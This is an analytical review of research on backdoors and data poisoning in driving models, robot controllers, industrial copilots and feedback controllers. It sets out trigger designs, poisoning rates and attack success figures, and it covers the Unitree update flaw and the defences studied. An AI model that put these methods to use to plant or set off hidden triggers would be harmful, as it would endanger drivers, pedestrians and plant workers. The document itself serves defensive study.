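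A model that inherits weights could inherit a backdoor in them. Alibaba, or an intruder who changed the files before NVIDIA downloaded them, would have had the access needed to plant one. That access is not evidence that anyone did so, and none of these documents reports a backdoor in Qwen3-VL or in any model derived from it.

NVIDIA intends Alpamayo as a teacher for smaller student models, so its lineage does not mean that cars run Alibaba's model. If the trigger never appears in the scenes a developer uses for distillation, the student has little opportunity to learn the response to it, though this is an inference, not a result from testing Alpamayo. Still, many manufacturers could use the same teacher. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* presents inheriting better reasoning "from a single open release" as an advantage, but driving systems could inherit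 the release's faults in the same way.

Fine-tuning keeps the inherited weights and adjusts them, so a backdoor is more likely to survive. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that control robot arms. The attacker has full control of a base model, but only until its release, and users then fine-tune it on clean data. After fine-tuning, the backdoor's attack success rate on a real arm was still 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for an earlier attack, BadVLA.

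Those rates combine how far the trigger lowers the robot's success at its task with how well the robot works without the trigger, so they are not simple shares of trials. In one set of simulated tasks, the backdoored robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it, which gave a rate of 96.6%.

The two attacks stored the backdoor in different parts of the model. Fine-tuning changed the parts that handle images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movement. Zhou and colleagues confined their backdoor to the image and language parts, which barely changed. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning therefore depends partly on where the attacker places it.

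In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a language model and then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. This weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, as the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one without the backdoor, so a user testing it on that task would have seen almost no sign of the attack. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened their backdoors slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

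A shared model can also carry a backdoor in its program instead of its weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), researchers added dormant logic that alters a vision-language model's internal signals when a trigger appears. The attacker doesn't have to poison any data, and retraining alone would not remove the logic because fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves the code intact. This kind of backdoor is easier to inspect than one in the weights, since a reviewer can read the code. NVIDIA distributes the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super in Safetensors, a format meant to hold numbers and no executable code, but users still need the model's separate source code, which a reviewer would have to check for such a backdoor.

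### Plant archives and controller code

In an industrial plant, training data often comes from the historian, the plant's archive of measurements. To poison it, an attacker needs write access to the archive or control of an instrument that feeds it. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) covers both an attacker who influences the measurements during an experiment and one who changes the file afterwards. In the paper's tests, even very small changes made the resulting controllers much worse.

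Falsified records can also look physically reasonable. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), the attacker replaces the stored history of the plant's state before engineers compute a controller from it. The false history matches a path the system could have followed, so a check for impossible values would find nothing. Comparing the records with a protected second copy would reveal the change. The attack has no trigger and makes the controller unstable in ordinary use, so engineers would have a good chance of noticing in simulation or the first trials, whereas a backdoored controller would probably pass those trials.

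Fine-tuning a large network leaves traces of the old weights, but engineers who recompute a small controller's gains from clean records replace the old values completely. If the false records are still in the archive, the fault will return the next time engineers compute the gains from it.

Attackers could also reach a plant indirectly, through the language models that engineers can use to write code for programmable logic controllers. In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several language models to write malicious controller code when a request contained a trigger. The attack worked 82.92% of the time on average. The attacker has to supply or alter the language model but does not need access to the plant's network. An engineer can read the code before installing it, but the malicious versions closely resembled harmless ones and passed the researchers' quality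 checks. Replacing the language model later would not repair code already running.

### Insiders and software updates

Insiders can misuse the access their jobs give them. An employee who prepares data can change labels, and one who handles finished models can change weights. Zhang and colleagues also mention employees of outside companies that train models for a fee. Fine-tuning cannot weaken or remove a backdoor added after the last round of training, at least until the maker trains the next version. The maker could detect such a change by comparing the released weights with those that training produced, unless the same insider controls both copies. Restricting access also helps, and NVIDIA says it limited access to the data and models for Cosmos-Reason2 to what each role required.

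Finally, an attacker who can make a machine accept a false update can replace the whole model, however the original was trained. The replacement stays in place until a genuine update overwrites it, which the attacker may be able to prevent by also interfering with the update process.

One vulnerability of this type, CVE-2026-1442, affects robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The security company VicOne links it to backdoored AI models in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*. VicOne argues that attackers could build an update containing such a model and deliver it silently through Unitree's own update channel.

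The official records support only part of this. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) confirms that an unauthorised person can alter Unitree's update files and that the robots will then accept them as trusted. It covers all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. But it notes "no publicly-documented mechanism" for inserting altered updates without the owner's knowledge, which contradicts VicOne's claim of silent delivery. The entry does not mention AI models.

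*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the disclosure by AHA!, the hacker group that assigned the number, attributes the flaw to how Unitree's robots check updates. They use a secret that anyone can extract from Unitree's software, and no digital signature proves who made the file. Someone with special access to a robot could overwrite its entire operating system, presumably including any model stored there, though none of these records demonstrates this. AHA! adds that the flaw would be much more serious if combined with a way into the update process itself.

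*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.8 out of 10. CISA notes in MITRE's record, *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026), that a proof of concept exists, that attackers cannot automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control.

VicOne also cites BadVLA as proof that backdoors in robot models persist through fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found that most of BadVLA's effect disappears when users fine-tune on clean data, but that their own attack persists.

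### Incidents outside the laboratory

None of these records and reports describes a confirmed backdoor in a model that was running a vehicle, robot or plant. VicOne's example of a warehouse robot that ignores obstacles near a yellow floor marker is hypothetical. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but the example in their summary, a poisoned intrusion detector, is also hypothetical.

Ordinary supply-chain attacks have hit software that AI developers use. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP compromised several widely used tools, including LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models. According to VicOne, the attackers stole credentials, and the compromised packages were available for about three hours. The attack was discovered only because a mistake in the malicious code caused a crash. Stolen credentials could let an intruder reach training data or model files, but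 VicOne does not report that anyone altered a model.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. These records are a small part of what incident databases hold, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no incident to report. If one caused a crash, investigators might attribute the crash to an ordinary perception error unless they had the model's weights and a reason to examine them.

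## Hidden triggers in vehicle perception and driving models

Since 2022, researchers have planted backdoors in models that detect lanes, locate other vehicles, describe road scenes and drive. Their tests differ in how closely they reproduce the conditions of a real accident. In a digital test, software adds the trigger to recorded sensor data. In an outdoor test, a sensor records a physical object that serves as the trigger, and the researchers run the model on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a real or simulated vehicle, so each error changes what the sensors measure next. A success rate from a digital test measures how a model responds to edited recordings, and a crash would require several further failures.

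### What a physical trigger must survive

Distance, light and weather change how a physical trigger looks to the car's sensors. The attacker usually trains the model to recognise the trigger with edited recordings, so the backdoor works only if the model responds to the real object in the same way. A traffic cone may cover a few dozen pixels from far away and thousands from close up. Its colour changes at dusk, rain blurs its outline, and another car can hide half of it. The type of sensor also matters, because lidar records how strongly a surface reflects its laser, which a camera image doesn't show. The car's software also shrinks each image before the model receives it, which can remove small details.

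*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results of earlier attacks to changes in viewpoint, weather and light. Its attack, BadLANE, uses a trigger with no set shape, so that many different patches of mud on the road or dirt on the lens can activate the backdoor. BadLANE raised the average attack success rate by 25.15% over earlier methods.

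A backdoor that responds to many shapes of mud has a drawback for the attacker, because mud that nobody placed deliberately is more likely to trigger it.

### Objects and dirt on the road

A lane detector marks the lane boundaries in a camera image, and the car uses them to stay in its lane. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, carried out the first physical backdoor attack on such a model. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 motorway training images in TuSimple, a public dataset. In each altered image, they redrew a lane boundary so that it led out of the lane. They then trained lane detectors of four designs on the altered dataset.

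A lane detector produces curves and not labels, so counting wrong labels would not work. Han and colleagues measured an angle instead. Let g be the line from the car to the end of the true lane, and t the line from the car to the end of the predicted one. The error α is the angle between them:

cos α = (g · t) / (‖g‖ ‖t‖)

With the cones in the picture, the four backdoored detectors were wrong by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, compared with 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for clean detectors. Poisoning twenty images, about 0.6% of the training set, was enough to cause errors of 15.8 to 24.6 degrees.

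Han and colleagues also made a version that is harder to find in the data. Each poisoned image looked ordinary, with correct lane markings and no cones. But the researchers had adjusted its pixels so that when the training software shrank it, it became a different picture, with cones and a bend in the other direction. The resulting errors were 21 to 35 degrees. The attack is visible in the shrunken copies but not in the original images. The attacker must know or guess which of a few common shrinking methods the developer uses.

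The researchers then ran the backdoored detectors on two real vehicles, a development car from Baidu's Apollo programme and a small unmanned ground vehicle. In one test, the ground vehicle's detector marked a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. Han and colleagues present these outdoor results as example images and videos, without success rates, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how often it would.

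Later work focused on more natural-looking triggers. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone that matched the surrounding road. Their attack, DBALD, made the detected lanes disappear, shift sideways or rotate. When they asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned images, it flagged only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

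DBALD's average success rates were 81–95% on TuSimple but 66–76% on CULane, a larger dataset with crowded city streets. For attacks that shift or rotate lanes, the success rate is the share of predicted lane points that fell within 20 pixels of the attacker's target. For attacks that remove lanes, it is the share of lanes that disappeared.

The attack succeeded less often when the trigger was smaller or the scene was darker. With one detector, reducing the mud patch to a quarter of its width and height lowered the success rate from 74% to 32%. At night, the rate fell from 75% to 67% for mud and from 74% to 70% for cones, which stand out better in the dark.

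The team also photographed real triggers on closed roads. The attack succeeded on 57% of 100 images with cones and 62% of 50 images with mud. When software added rain to the cone images, the success rate on them fell to 45%. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop from the digital results to not having retrained the model on images from these roads. An attacker who poisons a manufacturer's data would often face the same mismatch, so the outdoor figures are probably the better guide. However, the model was tested on separate images, not while steering a car.

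### Reflective surfaces and lidar

Each lidar point has a position and an intensity, the strength of the returning light. If a digital trigger is added to training data with the wrong intensity, the model may learn a pattern that no real object produces. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *MOBA* by choosing the trigger's material first. They calculated how various surfaces reflect laser light at the wavelength most car lidars use, then gave the digital trigger the intensity they expected from the real one.

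Chaturvedi and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter part of a public dataset but does not know which model the victim will train on it. Their trigger is a small painted plate that looks like a "Baby on Board" sign on the back of a car. When a backdoored lidar detector scans a car with this plate, it draws a box around the car that is far too small, or no box.

The researchers trained the models on KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested them on about 500 outdoor recordings made with their own lidar and camera. The shrinking attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against three lidar detectors. Its success rate was between 89% and 96% from the left, the right and straight behind. It was 100% at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at long range. A drop only at medium range is hard to explain, so each group may have contained few recordings.

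The shrinking figures are ambiguous because Chaturvedi and colleagues define success as "the proportion by which the bounding box sizes are reduced", which could mean the share of boxes that shrank or the amount by which they shrank. A smaller box is less dangerous than a missing one because a planner would still have an obstacle in its path and might well brake for it, though it could misjudge where the obstacle begins.

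The success rate depended heavily on the material. It was 96% for plates coated with a pigment that scatters light in all directions, 78% for copper plates, 46–51% for paper signs and 37% for aluminium plates. Aluminium probably did worse than paper because smooth metal reflects the laser like a mirror and sends most of it away from the sensor. The paper result is a problem for the attacker because many families put signs like these on their cars, and a backdoor that often responded to them would probably cause unexplained errors during ordinary testing.

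Older lidar attacks, including the 2022 attack by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, succeeded only 34–50% of the time in the same recordings. But Chaturvedi and colleagues had replaced the original triggers with their own small sign, while the 2022 attack was designed to use a much larger object on the roof. The comparison shows that modelling the material helps a small trigger, but it doesn't show that the older attacks fail with their original triggers.

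### The movements of other vehicles

A trigger can be the movement of other vehicles rather than an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a manoeuvre by two nearby cars, such as passing the victim on both sides at the same moment, to make the backdoored car turn sharply left or brake. The attackers can keep their own cars within normal driving behaviour, so a witness would have little reason to suspect them.

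The attack targeted driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives with a reward for each action. The attacker adds drives that contain the trigger manoeuvre, replaces the agent's correct response with a dangerous one, and raises the reward for it. Chen and colleagues found that this alone produced a backdoor that similar manoeuvres could also set off. For example, a car that had learned to react to two passing vehicles also reacted to one. They therefore added drives that paired similar manoeuvres with correct responses, which cut the failure rate under such manoeuvres from 78–100% of trips to at most 13%.

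All tests took place in the MetaDrive driving simulator, with the agent controlling the car. The main agent failed to reach its destination in every trip where two cars passed at once, on easy, medium and hard maps. A more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes while the other overtakes, caused failure in 90% of trips on the easy map and 56% on the hard one. Another agent, which simply imitates the recorded drives, was hardly affected on the hard map, failing in 31% of trips with the trigger and 35% without it.

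This is the only one of the vehicle studies with success rates from closed-loop driving, but its simulator leaves out perception. MetaDrive gives the agent 259 numbers describing its speed, its route and the distances to surrounding objects, with no camera images or raw lidar data. A real car would have to work out other cars' movements from its sensors, and errors in doing so could make a trigger harder to distinguish from a near miss.

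Chen and colleagues also checked how rare their triggers are, using recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Simultaneous passing made up 0.13% of all passing events, or about one in 770. They conclude that it seldom occurs in daily driving, which is true for a single trip. But a car passed 50 times a day would meet the trigger by chance roughly every 15 days, and a manufacturer with a hundred such test cars could expect several unexplained swerves a day. Ordinary road testing would probably expose this backdoor unless the attacker chose a much rarer trigger.

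### Language and video models

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor triggered by everyday objects in two general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They assume the attacker supplies the model and controls its training. When asked for a safe action, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 advised sudden acceleration in 92% of 100 real photographs of people with a red balloon. With a traffic cone as the trigger, the rate was 65%, based on only 25 photographs.

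The same team found that further training on 3,000 clean driving images brought the attack's success rate close to zero. But the robot-arm backdoor of Zhou and colleagues mostly survived fine-tuning, because they had designed it to. A buyer who adapts a purchased model to their own driving data may therefore remove a simple backdoor without knowing it was there, but cannot count on doing so.

A more recent attack, described by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combines two triggers, graffiti on buildings and a question in a different language (for example, Chinese instead of English). They summarise the result as a 90% success rate from 10% poisoning. In their detailed results, however, the success rate at 10% poisoning was 100%, and 90% is the average over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10% for the larger of two models.

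The two triggers contributed very unequally. For the larger model, changing the language alone had an average success rate of 95%, higher than combining both triggers, while graffiti alone averaged 12%. The smaller model was more sensitive to graffiti, at 30%. The attack is weak if it is purely physical, because a person at the roadside can paint a wall but cannot choose the language in which the car's software prompts the model. The attacker would also need a second route into the car, or a passenger who talks to the model directly.

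The experiment was entirely digital, and an image generator added the graffiti. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of perhaps 20 triggered examples. The model that Wang and colleagues call DriveVLM is a small research model for answering questions about road scenes, with 235 million or 769 million parameters. It is different from the larger system of the same name by Tian and colleagues.

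The last of these attacks targets a model's predictions of the next few moments. A video world model uses recent camera frames to predict the ones that follow, and a second model can use this prediction to choose a path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked an open-source pair of this type, VaViM, which predicts the frames, and VaVAM, which chooses the path. Each training clip had four past frames and four future frames. In the poisoned clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the past frames and left the future frames unchanged, with no rider, so VaViM learned to predict that such a rider would disappear.

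VaVAM's training data contained no false driving paths, but it relied on VaViM's representation of the scene. In clips where the rider was present throughout, the predicted video omitted the rider 92.5% of the time. In 86.2% of clips, the video omitted the rider and the chosen path continued forward when the car should have yielded. The corresponding figure for a clean pair of models was 12.5%, so the poisoning accounts for most but not all of the failures.

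BadDreamer was less precise than its main figures suggest. A rider in blue caused the combined failure in 24.6% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. These rates are about two to two and a half times the clean models' rate for the yellow rider, so someone testing the system on ordinary cyclists might notice a problem. The training clips are also a weakness because they show a rider vanishing between two frames, which is physically impossible. A filter that looks for implausible motion, like the one NVIDIA describes for its own data, could reject them, but a check of the driving paths would not.

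### From a wrong detection to a crash

The table adds the poisoning rates and the effect on ordinary performance, and shows how far each team took its test.

| Study | Poisoning rate | Result with the trigger | Performance without the trigger | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0.6–2.8% | Direction wrong by 18.5–25.7° | Error of 0.5–2.7°, about the same as clean models | Real vehicles, example runs only |
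| Liao and colleagues | 10% | 66–95% digital, 57–62% outdoors | Accuracy 0.1–3.1 points lower | Outdoor still images |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | 15% | 90–96% for shrinking boxes | Average precision of about 90% | Outdoor recordings |
| Chen and colleagues (main agent, left turn) | 10% | 56–100% of trips failed | 0–34% of trips failed, against 0–23% for a clean agent | Closed-loop simulation |
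| Ni and colleagues (LLaVA-1.5) | Half of the fine-tuning examples | 65–92% on real photographs | General test scores within 0.5 points | Photographs |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5–10% | 75–100% with both triggers | Better on some language scores, worse on others | Digital |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% | 86.2% | No worse on image quality or path error | Digital |

Several of these papers move quickly from a wrong output to a collision. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

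1. The trigger activates the backdoor through the car's own sensors while the car is moving at road speed.
2. The error lasts long enough to affect the car's path.
3. No other sensor or model corrects it.
4. The planner turns it into a dangerous movement.
5. Neither the driver nor an emergency system stops the car before it hits something.

If p₁ is the probability that the first premise holds, and each later p is the probability that its premise holds given all those before it, then

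P(crash) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅

A digital or outdoor success rate is, at best, an estimate of p₁. Suppose p₁ is 0.9 and each of the other probabilities is 0.5. The product is about 0.06, so an attack with a 90% success rate would cause a crash roughly once in 18 attempts. The 0.5 values are made up for illustration, and the true values could be much higher or lower. An attacker can also try more than once. If 20 cars with the same backdoor passed the same trigger, and their chances of crashing were independent, the probability of at least one crash would be 69%. Their chances would not be fully independent, because a planner that corrects the error in one car would probably correct it in the next.

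**Speed.** None of the seven teams gives a success rate for a real car at a stated road speed. Liao and colleagues' results on trigger size suggest why this omission matters. An object that is 40 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 10 pixels wide at 40 metres. If the backdoor responds reliably only to the larger image, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will pass the object about 0.7 seconds after coming within 10 metres of it. Motion blur would reduce the success rate a little further, since artificial blur lowered it from 57% to 48% in their tests. Triggers that travel with the victim largely avoid this problem, because a sign on the car in front or two cars in the neighbouring lanes can stay in range for minutes.

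One wrong frame rarely matters, because driving software usually combines several. The attack succeeded on 57% of the outdoor cone images. If errors in successive frames were independent, it would succeed on five in a row only 6% of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so an error in one makes an error in the next much more likely, and the true figure is between 6% and 57%. BadDreamer gives some direct evidence, since its combined failure rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8% when some clips showed the rider in only some of the four frames. So a rider briefly hidden by a parked van would be less likely to disappear from the prediction.

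How long an error must last to take a car out of its lane depends on the size of the error. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and pointed 23 degrees away from its lane would move sideways at more than 5 metres per second and leave the lane in well under a second. However, a car cannot change direction instantly, and the angles Han and colleagues measured describe where the detector placed the end of the lane, not how far the car turned.

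Sensor fusion is the usual safeguard against the failure of a single sensor, and MOBA is the only one of these attacks that researchers tested against it. They used MVX-Net, which merges camera and lidar data inside one network. In the poisoned training data, only the lidar data contained the trigger, and the camera images were genuine. The shrinking attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The attack that makes cars disappear succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 95% against one of the lidar-only detectors. The camera data may have helped lower that rate, although the two models also differ in other ways.

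This result is not very surprising, because the whole network learned from the false boxes and so learned to ignore the camera data whenever the trigger was present. Late fusion, which uses a separate network for each sensor, would be harder to attack because poisoned lidar data would leave the camera's detections intact. MOBA does not cover that case. A car that relies only on cameras has no second kind of sensor to check them against, though it may have a map that can reveal lane errors.

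The strongest evidence that a planner will act on a false picture of the road comes from models that learned to rely on that picture. Judging from the figures in BadDreamer, VaVAM drove on in about 93% of the clips in which VaViM had removed the rider. Chen and colleagues' agents produce steering and throttle commands themselves, so no separate planner can overrule them. Nor can a planner overrule a backdoor in the controller, like that of Burbano and colleagues.

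The evidence that a backdoor would change how a car drives is weakest for vision-language models. Ni and colleagues measured whether the model wrote "accelerate suddenly" but did not test whether any software would act on it. In Waymo's cars, such a model only supplies hints to another model. For lane detectors, the danger depends largely on the kind of error. If all the lanes vanish, a planner can detect the failure and slow down or alert the driver. A lane that has moved sideways by a plausible amount gives no such warning, so it is the more dangerous error, even though DBALD usually had its highest success rates with disappearing lanes.

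Most of these tests had no driver who could intervene and no separate emergency brake. In two of them, the attack endangers the person who displays the trigger, either the pedestrian holding the balloon or the yellow rider. An independent braking system that detected that person would defeat either attack, regardless of the main model's output. Such a system would have little time to respond if an attack made the car turn sharply into the next lane at speed.

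Only Han and colleagues completed the whole chain with a real vehicle. Its detector misread the bend, its software followed the false lane, and the vehicle left the road. This refutes the claim that physical triggers can never cause a collision. But the vehicle was small and steered by one camera's view of the lane, so the test doesn't show whether premises 3 and 5 hold in a production car.

### Research models and products

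Success rates of 86% or 96% in research models do not estimate the vulnerability of any car on sale. KITTI, a research dataset, has 3,712 training frames, while NVIDIA lists about 115,000 hours of video for its newest driving model. The research models mostly use one or two sensors and have no safety layer. Their developers also did not filter the data for poisoned examples, because they were inserting them deliberately.

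The objection's numbers are right, but they are weaker evidence of safety. The attacks worked on four lane-detector designs and three types of lidar network, which suggests that they do not depend on a peculiarity of one model. Han and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Baidu's Apollo used one of the four lane-detector designs and that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, used another. A larger dataset is also not a reliable defence if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

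Published tests stop at research models partly because testing a product the same way would require poisoning its training data, which only the manufacturer can do lawfully. The lack of a successful attack on a production car is therefore weak evidence that one is impossible. A manufacturer could test this by training a backdoored copy of its own system and driving it past the trigger on a closed track, with the other sensors, the planner and the emergency brake all working. The test would replace the current guesses for p₂ to p₅ with measured values.

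## Hidden triggers in feedback controllers, industrial monitors and robots

Besides the models that interpret camera and lidar data, researchers have attacked feedback controllers, industrial monitors and the models that run robot arms. They tampered with these components' training data or training process, mostly in simulation.

### Stability and amplification

A feedback controller, such as adaptive cruise control, measures the effect of each correction before it makes the next, so it can cope with unpredicted disturbances such as a hill or a gust of wind. It can also overshoot by reacting to an error that its previous correction has already removed.

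Engineers can compute the gains of both PID and LQR controllers from recorded drives. For cruise control, a PID controller uses only the gap to the car ahead. The LQR that Burbano and colleagues tested also uses the relative speed, the car's own acceleration and the accumulated gap error. LQR tuning minimises a running total of squared errors and squared commands, so that the car stays near its target without accelerating or braking hard.

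The finished controller must be stable, which means that errors die away once a disturbance stops. But stability doesn't prevent a large error while the disturbance continues. A loop with one error x and one disturbance d shows the difference:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + d(k)

This loop is stable whenever a lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a is −0.5 in one design and −0.9 in another. A constant disturbance of 1 leaves a steady error of 1/(1 − a), which is 0.67 in the first design and 0.53 in the second. If the disturbance alternates between +1 and −1, the size of the error becomes 1/(1 + a), which is 2 in the first design and 10 in the second. An engineer who tested only constant disturbances would prefer the second design, although it amplifies the alternating disturbance tenfold.

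The frequency response of a system gives this amplification, or gain, for disturbances of every frequency ω. The H-infinity norm is the largest gain at any frequency:

‖G‖∞ = max |G(e^jω)| over all ω

In the example, the norm is 2 for the first design and 10 for the second. For a system with several inputs and outputs, the norm uses the largest singular value of G instead of the absolute value. This singular value is the most that G amplifies any combination of inputs. Engineers often state gains in decibels, calculated as 20·log₁₀(gain), so 0 decibels means no amplification and 20 decibels means amplification by a factor of ten.

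### A controller that over-reacts to one rhythm

In BADControl, Burbano and colleagues altered recorded runs so that the tuning software produced a stable controller with an unusually high gain at one frequency. The controller drives normally unless it receives a signal at that frequency. Control engineers normally try to keep this peak gain, called the H-infinity norm, small. The attacker needs access to the data, a model of the vehicle's dynamics and knowledge of the tuning method.

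The alterations can be small. In one lane-keeping test with an LQR, the researchers changed 10% of the recorded values, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the data. The peak gain rose from 0 decibels (no amplification) to 7.96 decibels (2.5 times). Changing every value within the same limit raised it to 14 decibels (five times).

The attacker triggers the backdoor in cruise control by speeding up and slowing down in a regular pattern two cars ahead of the victim. The car in between has a clean cruise controller, which follows the attacker's speed and so passes the pattern on to the victim. If the attack works, the victim hits the middle car and the attacker drives away undamaged.

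The team ran 140 simulations in CARLA, a driving simulator, at speeds of 72 to 104 kilometres an hour. The share of attacks that caused a crash depended on how hard the attacker accelerated and braked:

| Attacker's maximum acceleration | Clean controllers | Backdoored PID | Backdoored LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In one run at 72 kilometres an hour, the victim car consistently reacted late. It kept braking after the car ahead had sped up, then accelerated to 100 kilometres an hour as the car ahead slowed down. It braked too late and hit that car while going about 19 kilometres an hour faster.

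The clean controllers' zero crash rates are strong evidence that the poisoning caused the crashes. However, the crash rates under attack depend on demanding conditions. At 5 metres per second squared, a car reaches 100 kilometres an hour from rest in under six seconds, so the most reliable attacks involve conspicuous driving. The cars also followed at 15 or 20 metres, between half a second and one second of travel at these speeds, while drivers are commonly told to leave two seconds. The victims had no evasive system such as emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

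The attacker does not have to reproduce the trigger exactly. Random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, and with errors of up to 1 metre per second squared, 60% of the crashes still occurred. This tolerance could also expose the backdoor during road tests, because some stop-and-go traffic might contain enough of the trigger rhythm to cause unexplained lurches. The experiments did not cover congested traffic.

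### Lane keeping and small robots

For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches on the road. Each patch shifts the car's measurement of the lane centre, so evenly spaced patches make the measurement oscillate regularly when the car holds a steady speed. The frequency is the car's speed divided by the spacing, so it falls by 20% if the car drives 20% slower. The researchers tested a constant speed, but a real attacker would have to guess the victim's speed or rely on the speed limit.

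They measured how far the car crossed the line as a share of its width:

encroachment = (largest distance from lane centre − 0.755 m) / 2.09 m

The car is 2.09 metres wide and the lane is 3.6 metres wide, so the car touches the line when it is (3.6 − 2.09)/2 = 0.755 metres off centre. With the backdoored PID controller, up to 61.99% of the car's width crossed the line. The car's greatest distance from the lane centre was therefore 0.755 + 0.6199 × 2.09, or about 2.05 metres, which put its midpoint 25 centimetres beyond the line. With the backdoored LQR, up to 43.03% of the car's width crossed the line, and the greatest distance was about 1.65 metres.

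The figure for clean controllers was 0%, partly because the researchers had chosen the weakest disturbance that would bring a clean car to the line, 0.755 metres off centre. It is fairer to compare the distances. With the poisoned PID controller, the car deviated by 2.05 metres, about 2.7 times as far as the clean car.

Burbano and colleagues also tested cruise control on two small robotic vehicles in their laboratory. The victim followed directly behind the attacker at 1 metre per second, with target gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 metres. When the attacker varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, the backdoored robot crashed in 50% of trials. When the variation was up to 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second, it crashed every time. The clean robot never crashed. There were few runs, but they show that the backdoor also works with real sensors and motors at walking pace.

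### A search that missed the backdoor

To see whether existing tools would find the fault, the team had Acero, a program that looks for dangerous driving manoeuvres in simulation, control the attacker's car. In 30 runs and more than 15 hours of searching per controller, Acero found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR.

Acero uses a greedy search that picks, at each step, the throttle and brake action that most reduces the time until the victim would hit the car ahead. The successful attack has to increase that time for a while first so that the swings can build up, and Acero never does this. A search that plans several steps ahead might succeed more often.

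Anyone who has the controller's gains and a model of the car can also calculate the frequency response directly. The backdoored cruise-control LQR had a gain of 5.2 at the frequency it amplified most, which would probably stand out on a plot. The PID controller's peak gain was only 1.5, which might pass as an ordinary design choice but was enough for a 100% crash rate under the harder manoeuvres.

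### Two defences during tuning

The first defence is regularisation, the penalty on large gains that many tuning methods already include. A stronger penalty makes the gains less sensitive to small changes in the data. Burbano and colleagues tried a wide range of penalty strengths and reported the lowest peak gain that they reached:

| Backdoored controller | Peak without regularisation | Peak with regularisation |
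|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB (1.5 times) | 0.93 dB (1.1 times) |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB (5.2 times) | 14.31 dB (5.2 times) |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB (2.5 times) | 3.67 dB (1.5 times) |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB (1.9 times) | 0 dB (no amplification) |

(The paper is inconsistent about the lane-keeping LQR, whose unregularised peak is 5.44 decibels here and 7.96 in the test of poisoning rates.)

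Regularisation gave the cruise-control LQR no protection. In LQR tuning, the penalty acts on intermediate quantities, from which the software can still compute a controller with a sharp peak. In PID tuning, it acts directly on the gains, and a very strong penalty pushes them all towards zero. This has a drawback, because a controller with gains near zero hardly responds to anything. The results include peak gain but not how well the regularised controllers still follow a target.

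The second defence, robust optimisation, limits the peak directly. It applies to LQR controllers and chooses the gains K as follows:

minimise L(K), subject to ‖G‖∞ ≤ γ for every alteration Δ no larger than ε

Here L(K) measures ordinary performance, γ is the highest gain the engineer will accept, and ε is the largest change an attacker might have made to any recorded value. The true recordings must lie within ε of the ones the engineer has, so if the peak gain stays below γ for every set of recordings in that range, it also stays below γ for the true set. There are infinitely many such sets, but the matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, reduces the conditions to a single matrix inequality that standard software can solve.

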